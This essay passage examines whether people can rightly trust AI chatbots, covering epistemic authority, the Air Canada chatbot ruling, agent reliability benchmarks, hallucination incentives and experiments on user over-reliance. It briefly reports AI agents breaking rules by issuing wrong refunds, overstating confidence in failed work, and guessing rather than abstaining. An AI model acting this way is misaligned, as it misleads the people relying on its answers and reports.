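*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which makes room for this reply. Roughly, A is an authority for a person on a subject if she correctly believes that A, being in a much better position than she is, is able and prepared to help her reach her epistemic goals there. Authority in this sense is relative, so a pharmacy student may have it for a patient but not for a pharmacist. A chatbot could satisfy most of the definition, although it is unclear what it would mean for software to be prepared to help. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*,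 hold that expertise also requires understanding, and conclude that AI systems cannot have expertise and can have at most a weak kind of authority.

A definition of authority can also be too broad. Rico Hauswald counts anything as an authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should adopt the belief it points to. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age.

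Duede gives the best reason for resisting the comparison. He imagines a physicist who believes a theorem because a respected mathematician says that it is true and that other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. The physicist cannot assess the proof, but those mathematicians have. Even if a deep learning model has reasons for its output, nobody can assess them, including experts. Techniques for showing which parts of an input most influenced an output only estimate how the output would change if the input did.

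This is convincing for models that produce only a label or a number, the kind Duede had in mind. A chatbot can also write out a proof or name a clinical trial, and a competent person can check either without knowing how the system arrived at it. The patient is in much the same position as the physicist if pharmacists have checked the grounds the chatbot gives, but not if all she has is the word "safe".

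### Chains of trust in science

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI threatens the way scientists depend on one another. Many philosophers, following Hardwig, hold that scientists who cannot check their colleagues' work have to trust them, in a sense that applies only to people who can answer for what they do. This account also covers instruments, as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it.

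Koskinen argues that with many AI systems there is no such person. Users can learn how an ordinary instrument works, but the computations in these systems are too fast and complex for any human being to follow. So the chain of trust ends in a machine, which can't take responsibility for anything. Her example is a small printed patch that researchers designed to mislead image classifiers. When the patch was in the picture, the classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else the picture showed, and the reason was not entirely clear. Koskinen is also concerned about value judgements, because a scientist who sorts data has to decide which kinds of error to risk, and her colleagues have to trust her to decide acceptably. When an AI system sorts the data, those decisions took shape in training, and nobody can vouch for them in the same way.

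Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record, but nobody can be sure that the plaques led her to the diagnosis. If trust required a complete account of how she reached it, nobody could trust any scientist. If trust requires only the kind of support she can give, developers can often give similar support for an AI model. They can use software to highlight the features that mattered most to a classification, then mask those features and see whether the model does worse.

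Koskinen had already answered an earlier version of this argument. She said that these after-the-fact explanations do not let other scientists check whether the classifications were morally and socially acceptable. Peters thinks they sometimes do, for instance when they show that a patient's race affected the result.

The two also disagree about responsibility. Peters objected that Koskinen's view would let developers disown a system's errors by saying they do not understand it. Koskinen replied that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool even if they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility for its workings. Peters wants to hold them epistemically responsible as well, because they choose the data, test the model and retrain it. He adds that responsibility and trust come in degrees, so uncertainty about a model's workings may reduce them without removing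 them.

*Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. On this view, scientists need strong empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the relevant context, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. They do not need to trust that anyone understands everything the system has learned.

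This answers Koskinen where the testers have another way to find out the truth. Laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, so researchers can compare the predictions with those measurements, and the chain of trust then ends with people who can answer for the comparison. Value judgements are harder to test. If a model sorts medical referrals into "urgent" and "not urgent", a high score may show only that it agrees with the labels somebody chose. A human colleague could not fully explain her own sorting either, as Peters points out, but her team can ask her to defend a doubtful case and can hold her to her answer next time.

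### Who answers for a wrong answer

On Hawley's account of trust, a person who answers a question commits herself to answering honestly. A chatbot is unlikely to have made such a commitment. It can produce an apology, but nobody can hold it to a commitment or make it suffer the consequences of an error. The company that developed it and the company that uses it to deal with customers are more likely to have made one.

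A Canadian tribunal decided a case of the second kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused him the reduction.

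Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

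The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can testify. It treated the answer much like a misprint in the pharmacy's interaction table, for which the publisher is responsible even though nobody intended it. The ruling is also relevant to Goldberg's point about thermometers. Nobody at the airline had vouched for that sentence, but the airline had invited customers to question the chatbot, and it had to pay damages for the wrong answer. Still, the airline only had a duty to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might not be liable for a rare mistake.

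The ruling does not bind other courts, and a later American case against a developer turned out differently. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation because ChatGPT had wrongly told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In 2025 a court in Georgia found for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The two decisions are compatible, because defamation has different requirements from negligence and Walters, unlike Moffatt, had not relied on the answer himself.

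They also fit the distinction between telling someone something and declining to vouch for it. A developer that warns users to check important answers resembles Hinchman's speaker who says "don't take my word for it". A pharmacy chain comes much closer to giving its word if it puts the same model on its website under its own name and invites customers to ask about their medicines. If that chatbot wrongly tells the patient that her medicines are safe to take together, she can fairly say that the chain let her down. Her complaint against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be weaker, though the developer could hardly rely on a small-print warning if it had advertised the chatbot as a source of medical advice.

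### The phrase "trustworthy AI"

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" has since become common in policy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the group, called the phrase conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Freiman has criticised it in the same terms. Mark Ryan argues that AI cannot be trusted because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, and Joshua Hatherley argues that trust involves believing that the other party has one's interests at heart. Most accounts that distinguish trust from reliance imply that these critics are right.

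Defenders of the phrase can appeal to a thinner notion of trust. On Nickel's account, as Koskinen describes it, to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. For Nguyen, it is to rely on something without question. Both accounts allow trust in machines. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that we can appropriately trust systems whose outputs nobody can explain if we have good inductive evidence about them, while Fan thinks their opacity rules this out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

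Much of this disagreement is about the word "trustworthy". If it means only that people have good grounds for relying on a system, everyone can agree that some AI systems are trustworthy for some tasks. The European guidelines also sensibly apply the word to the people and organisations behind a system. But a customer who reads that a chatbot is trustworthy may wrongly suppose that it cares whether she comes to harm, or blame it for an error when she should complain to the company.

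In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argue that encouraging moral trust in AI is wrong, because AI cannot be morally trustworthy, and also unnecessary. In their view, people need to know how far to rely on a system, and for that it is enough that the system is reliable and comes with an honest indication of its reliability, such as a score. They compare this to a person's ability to judge the quality of her own information before acting on it.

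This seems right about the chatbot itself. The patient does not need it to have goodwill, and a figure for its accuracy on questions like hers would be more useful to her than the word "trustworthy". But she can't check that figure either. A company could test its chatbot only on common medicines and print the result beside an answer about a rare one. So she still depends on the company, or on an independent tester, to be honest about which questions the figure covers.

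## Measured reliability of AI systems and measured reliance by their users

A company that prints an accuracy figure beside a chatbot's answer has to get that figure from tests. Researchers have tested many AI systems, and they have also tested users by giving them a mixture of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The 165 tasks from the first, GAIA, involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks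 to a customer and can issue refunds or cancel flights.

Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong entries in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Testers rely on the answer key to judge whether an agent succeeded, so an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Leaving out the faulty tasks therefore made nearly every agent's confidence a better guide to its success.

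The engineer's definition of reliability requires a settled idea of failure and known operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think AI agents do not yet have either, since an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are stricter, accepting a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

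Rabanser and colleagues measured four properties of AI agents that recur in safety standards for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three properties and leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

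Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of those runs that succeeded, the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The formula compares the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), with the largest value that variance can have, 0.25. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because consistency is not accuracy. (The published paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this score.)

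Five runs per task give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0 in the long run but average 0.2 with five runs, because chance makes its numbers of successes and failures unequal.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts. One always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest. The other has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each task.

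| | Same 60 tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency in the long run | 1 | 0.04 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |

A programmer who has automatic tests might prefer the inconsistent agent, since she can run it again until its code passes. An airline that lets an agent answer customers unsupervised would prefer the consistent one, because the airline can find out which tasks that agent fails at and give them to its staff, whereas the inconsistent one may fail at any task.

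The gap remains large for better agents. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 0.9997 chance of succeeding at least once in five runs but only a 0.33 chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure doesn't help the patient with the two medicines, because she can't tell which of the five answers are right.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another run, even though the researchers had turned off the main source of deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

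### Rewording the request

To test robustness, the researchers had another model write five paraphrases of each task. An agent's score is its accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. The researchers also made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data.

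Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many were sensitive to wording. Rewording a request reduced most leading models' accuracy only slightly on τ-bench, but reduced several models' accuracy considerably on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas an agent searching the open web for GAIA may start a different search.

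The score could understate the problem because it compares overall accuracy. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve, but it also solves ten new ones, it still scores 1. Two patients who asked the same question in different words could therefore get different answers from a system with a perfect robustness score.

### Confidence calibration and discrimination

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. They then measured confidence calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the degree to which stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

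A system can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose that two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. The first states 75 per cent confidence every time. The second states 95 per cent confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 45 per cent on the other 40, of which it gets 18 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second chatbot's stated confidence helps a user identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

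The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first chatbot scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues base their predictability score on the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. Their score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The two chatbots would get similar scores, about 0.81 and 0.87, even though only the second chatbot's confidence helps a user decide which answers to believe.

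Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. It was still poor on τ-bench, where all the agents were severely overconfident and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better. The agents were better calibrated on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they had solved from those they had failed. On GAIA, discrimination had hardly improved, and it had got worse in some of the newest models. These models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at recognising their own failures, so the improvement is of limited use to someone who sees only one answer.

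### Limits of these measurements

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each, when a different one might have given different results. They also note that turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. In the safety results, the newest models broke rules much less often than earlier ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged whether the agents had broken rules, so these results depend partly on that model's reliability.

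One objection is that reliability won't need separate measurement once models are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The objection still has some force short of that limit, because high accuracy restricts how low outcome consistency can be. An agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs can score as low as 0.04 for consistency, but one that succeeds in 95 per cent can't score below 0.81 in the long run. Accuracy sets no such minimum for discrimination, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time may be just as confident when it is wrong.

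Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas doesn't want the same list every time, although the patient does want the same answer every time, provided it is right. The researchers accept the objection and suggest that people weight the scores to suit their purposes.

### How success varies by task

OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

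The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves a model to its users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72 per cent for technical questions and 29 per cent for building environments to train and test models.

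The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as the helpline's average depended on its mix of common and rare questions. OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks its staff give to agents. Its researchers can usually find out whether an agent has succeeded, although TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

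### Why models guess

A system that recognised when it was likely to be wrong could decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to produce text like its examples. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can produce a plausible date but cannot work out the right one.

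Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score.

Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses gets, on average, 70 right and 30 wrong, while the model that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong. The guesser will rank higher on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but a patient would be better off with the model that abstains, because every answer it gives is right.

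Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. The guesser would then score 70 − 90 = −20, and the abstainer 60.

Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for an earlier model. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model was slightly more accurate over all the questions, but of the questions each model answered, the newer one got 46 per cent right and the older one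 24 per cent. These error rates do not carry over to ordinary questions, which are much easier.

A model that abstained on every question would make no mistakes but would be useless, so a fair report needs both the share of questions a system answers and the share of those answers that are right. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and then abstains or refers the question to a person. They also count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. This second rule is stricter than the patient needs for any single answer, but it makes sense for a tester who wants to predict how the system will do on the next question.

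### Trust and reliance in human factors research

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "trust" and "reliance" differently from philosophers. Pyae (2026) recounts in *Verification Without Distrust* that John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the machine's output.

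On this definition, a pilot can trust an autopilot even though it can't betray him or let him down. He can also trust an autopilot he never switches on, whereas most philosophers think of trust as a kind of reliance. Reliance in Holton's sense depends on how a person plans, but an experimenter can record only what a participant does. If the patient had decided to skip the cold remedy before the chatbot answered "unsafe", her behaviour wouldn't show whether she had relied on the answer.

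Pyae surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, and found a correlation of 0.01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them. The data were compatible with correlations from −0.15 to 0.17. Researchers in this field have usually expected people who trust a system more to check it less. Two-thirds of respondents said that they double-checked information before acting on it, though they may have overstated how much they check. Because the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, it could also have missed a weak connection.

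*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) examined users' trust in a tool that drafts reviews of scientific literature. The tool requires users to approve its work at several points before it continues. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

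Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would accept the tool's output unchecked, and that a required approval is no safeguard if people click through it. Their warning about approvals is sound, but trust ratings are weaker evidence than observations of what people approve. The study did not measure whether the summaries were correct, so it can't show that the 22 trusted the tool too much.

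### Right and wrong advice in an experiment

Experimenters call reliance appropriate when people accept a system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online and kept the results of 397. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and chose between them at random.

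One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model had generated with lower confidence shown in red or pink. A fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. They divided the rate at which people switched to good advice by the rate at which they switched to bad advice. If a group switches to good advice 60 per cent of the time and to bad advice 40 per cent of the time, its ratio is 1.5. If a warning lowers these rates to 45 and 30 per cent, over-reliance falls but the ratio is still 1.5, because people have become more reluctant to switch in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

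Much of what happened in the experiment was of this kind. On the logic questions, the highlighting and the missing answer helped people resist bad advice but also seemed to make them less willing to accept good advice. Only the reminder to verify improved the ratio on these questions by more than chance could explain, and nothing improved it by that much on the jars.

Participants answered 36.0 per cent of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1 per cent after seeing advice. They would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Because the advice was right about half the time, people who switched without regard to its quality would also have improved, so the improvement does not show that participants could recognise good advice. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision to accept or reject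 advice than after a right one.

The ratio can also be higher for a user who makes fewer correct decisions. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and one user accepts every answer and so makes 95 correct decisions. A second user tries to spot the errors and correctly judges 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers. She accepts 76 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, for a total of 80 correct decisions. If we applied the ratio to all 100 answers, the first user would score 1, the same as if she relied at random, and the second would score 4.

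The patient's situation also differs from the participants'. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions that people either know or don't know, because they wanted participants to be able to reason about the advice. The patient has no first answer to compare with the chatbot's and can't work out the right one by reasoning.

### Explanations, sources and warnings

Explanations might help users decide whether to rely on an answer by giving them reasons to assess. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first examined which features of ChatGPT's responses affected users' reliance, by having 16 people think aloud while answering questions with it. A controlled experiment with 308 participants then tested the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies.

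In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of how explanations affect people's reliance on AI responses. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made responses seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

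This pattern makes sense if a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. An explanation that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, so a user who notices the contradiction has reason for doubt. Sources help by making answers easier to check, but only if someone reads them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and Moffatt still relied on the answer.

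Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice when making diagnoses. The reminder that worked in the LSAT experiment may therefore be an exception, and Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears every time. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better in a study of three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, a warning that a chatbot is often wrong about rare drugs gives a patient a reason to be more careful with its answers about those drugs than with its other answers.

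The review also criticises how researchers measure these effects. Nearly all the studies record whether people relied on an answer, but few record whether they doubted it or tried to check it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. To improve a warning that has no effect on reliance, we need to know which of these happened.

People who use an accurate system may still reach wrong answers. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues that the review discusses, members of the public read descriptions of medical cases and had to identify what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models, which dated from 2024, named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when tested alone. People using the models did so in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms,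 and others did not take up a correct suggestion. A company could truthfully advertise the 95 per cent figure, but a patient could learn little from it about how well she would do with the system.

### Accepting right answers on poor grounds

In these experiments, people's reliance on an answer is only loosely related to whether it is correct. Even a perfect match would not show that they had good grounds for relying on it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that one user may accept a right answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because the screen design encourages her to defer. An experiment that records only whether users accepted the answer cannot distinguish these cases.

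If the patient believes only answers written in short sentences, her reliance will appear perfect in an experiment where those answers all happen to be right and the rest wrong. It will no longer appear perfect once the developer changes the chatbot's style. Conversely, if she checks a wrong answer against a normally excellent source that happens to contain the same error, her acceptance will count as over-reliance even though she had good grounds for it.

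A reliabilist could reply that a cue that reliably accompanies correct answers can justify belief even if the user can't say why it works. That would defend a user who trusts short answers if they were right for some lasting reason, but not if they only happened to be right in one experiment. Researchers could tell the difference by changing the cue while keeping the content of the answers the same, or by testing the same people again with new answers.

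Karnatak and colleagues propose a different standard, under which relying on a system's output is warranted only if the system meets three conditions. It must make the limits of its competence clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. It must let her inspect and challenge the basis of its answer. And it must not dismiss what she knows from her own experience, as a chatbot would if it ignored her report that a medicine had made her ill before.

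Each condition would help the patient, but requiring that she can inspect the basis of an answer is too strong if she has to judge the evidence herself. She can open a clinical trial that the chatbot cites and still not know whether it supports the answer. By that standard, Hardwig's layman could hardly ever be justified in relying on an expert. Karnatak and colleagues chiefly have professional work in mind, and the requirement is more reasonable for a pharmacist using the same chatbot, because she can tell from the trial whether it tested the two medicines together.

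## When to rely on an AI output one cannot check

The patient has a blocked nose, and the AI's answer is that the cold remedy is safe for her. She cannot test that answer, but she can still work out how likely it has to be that the answer is right before it makes sense to take the remedy.

### The threshold for relying

Let B be what she gains by relying on a right answer and L what she loses by relying on a wrong one, both compared with going without the remedy. If the chance that the answer is right is p, relying on it gains her pB − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

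p > L / (L + B)

If a comfortable night is worth 10 units to her and a harmful interaction would be a loss of 400, the threshold is 400/410, or about 97.6 per cent. If the worst she risked were a mild headache, a loss of 5 units, the threshold would be only one in three. She can only guess at these figures, and small changes in the threshold can matter more than they seem to. Doubling the loss from 400 to 800 raises the threshold by little more than a percentage point, to 98.8 per cent, but halves the share of errors she can accept, from 2.4 to 1.2 per cent.

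In this rule, p is the chance that the answer "safe" is right for a question like hers, which may be very different from the chatbot's overall accuracy.

She may also be able to call a pharmacist. If the call is 2 units of trouble and always settles whether the remedy is safe, she will take the remedy only when it is, so calling gains her pB − 2 on average. This is better than relying on the chatbot whenever the chance of an error is above 2/400, or 0.5 per cent. At p = 0.98, relying gains her 1.8 units on average and calling gains her 7.8. The call would still be worth making if the pharmacist caught only half of the chatbot's errors, as long as he never rejected a right answer. So a chatbot that is good enough to rely on when she has nobody to ask may not be good enough when she can call a pharmacist. But if p were below 20 per cent, she would do better to neither call nor take the remedy,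 and a check that took more than about 9.8 units of trouble would not be worth making at any value of p.

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect what a person knows as well as what she should do. In a well-known example, a man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers that the bank is open then. Many people would say that he knows it will be open if little depends on it, but that he doesn't know if a late deposit would ruin him. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, apply this view to computers and hold that a process needs a higher truth ratio to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. The decision rule doesn't depend on whether they are right. Someone who thinks that the stakes don't affect knowledge can say that, even when a late deposit would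 ruin him, the man knows the bank will be open but ought to check anyway.

### What a clean test can show

To meet her threshold, the chatbot must be wrong in no more than 10/410, or about 2.4 per cent, of cases like hers. Suppose a tester checks n of its answers, picked at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest error rate for which this chance is at least one in twenty. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this "rule of 3" to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody observed in a trial.

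Sixty clean checks are therefore consistent with an error rate of about 5 per cent, twice what the patient can accept. She needs about 122 clean checks. A tester who wants to be 99 per cent confident needs 187, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. If an error might do her 40,000 units of harm because it could kill her, she would need about 12,000 clean checks, more than most testers could carry out.

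A chatbot that never made a mistake would still have an upper bound of 5 per cent after 60 checks, so the bound is not an estimate of the error rate. The decision rule requires a probability, which someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely could get from a formula of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n clean checks, the chance that the next answer is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 40 clean checks would be enough to pass the patient's threshold. Requiring 122 is more cautious, but it doesn't depend on anyone's initial beliefs about the error rate. That caution seems sensible when thousands of patients will rely on the same test, because one lucky sample would mislead all of them.

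*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that readers of "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to checks for a chatbot's errors. If the tester notices only half of the chatbot's mistakes, 122 clean checks show only that its error rate is probably below about 4.9 per cent. Dividing the checks into groups also leaves fewer in each. If 20 of the 122 answers were about rare drugs, then even a tester who notices every mistake can conclude only that the error rate for rare drugs is probably below about 14 per cent.

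### From answers someone can check to answers nobody can

The bound applies only to the set of answers the tester sampled from. He can sample only answers he can check, but the patient wants to know about one she can't check.

Suppose that published guidance settles 90 per cent of the questions people ask. The chatbot gets 1 per cent of these wrong, because the guidance was in its training text, and 20 per cent of the remaining questions. A tester who marks its answers against the guidance will find an error rate of about 1 per cent however many he checks. Further checks will make that figure more precise, but a patient whose question the guidance doesn't cover still has a 20 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer.

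*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that an estimate of a model's reliability is only as good as the inputs it comes from and the reference used to mark the answers. In one of its examples, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a toy task about restacking blocks, which puts its reliability as a planner at 0.40. Anyone can check a Blocksworld plan by following the moves, but that method doesn't work for a plan to treat a patient, so the Blocksworld score may reveal little about how reliably GPT-4 plans treatment.

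A model's good test results may not carry over to new cases, even when the tester has graded every answer accurately. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) discusses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. Its developers took x-rays of people with Covid from one collection and x-rays of people without it from another. The collections also differed in irrelevant ways, such as how much space there was above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use these differences. It did excellently on test x-rays from the same two collections but less well on x-rays from elsewhere.

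Vandenburgh concludes that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. He compares a merely accurate model with the evidence in an imaginary lawsuit, in which a company runs 80 per cent of a city's buses and a bus has caused a crash. The company is probably responsible, but the figure is not directly connected to whose bus it was, and few people would want a court to punish the company on that basis alone.

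This seems too strict a condition for relying on an answer. A patient with a 99 per cent chance of being right may sensibly take the cold remedy even if she doesn't know that it is safe. But Vandenburgh's x-ray example shows why testers should care about which features a model uses. A model that responds to the space above people's shoulders will probably fail in a hospital that positions them differently, and a tester who has discovered that the model uses this feature can predict the failure.

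Testers can narrow the gap in other ways too. A specialist may be able to check an answer that the patient can't, so testers who employ specialists can sample questions like hers directly. To stand in for questions that nobody can answer yet, testers could use ones that researchers settled after the model was trained, such as whether two drugs interact. Questions that researchers settle quickly may still be easier than those that stay open, so testers will have to extrapolate to some extent, however many checks the model passes.

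### Letting a source vouch for itself

Relying on a chatbot's own answer about whether it is reliable would be circular, though asking it would be much easier than testing it independently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest to find out if he is.

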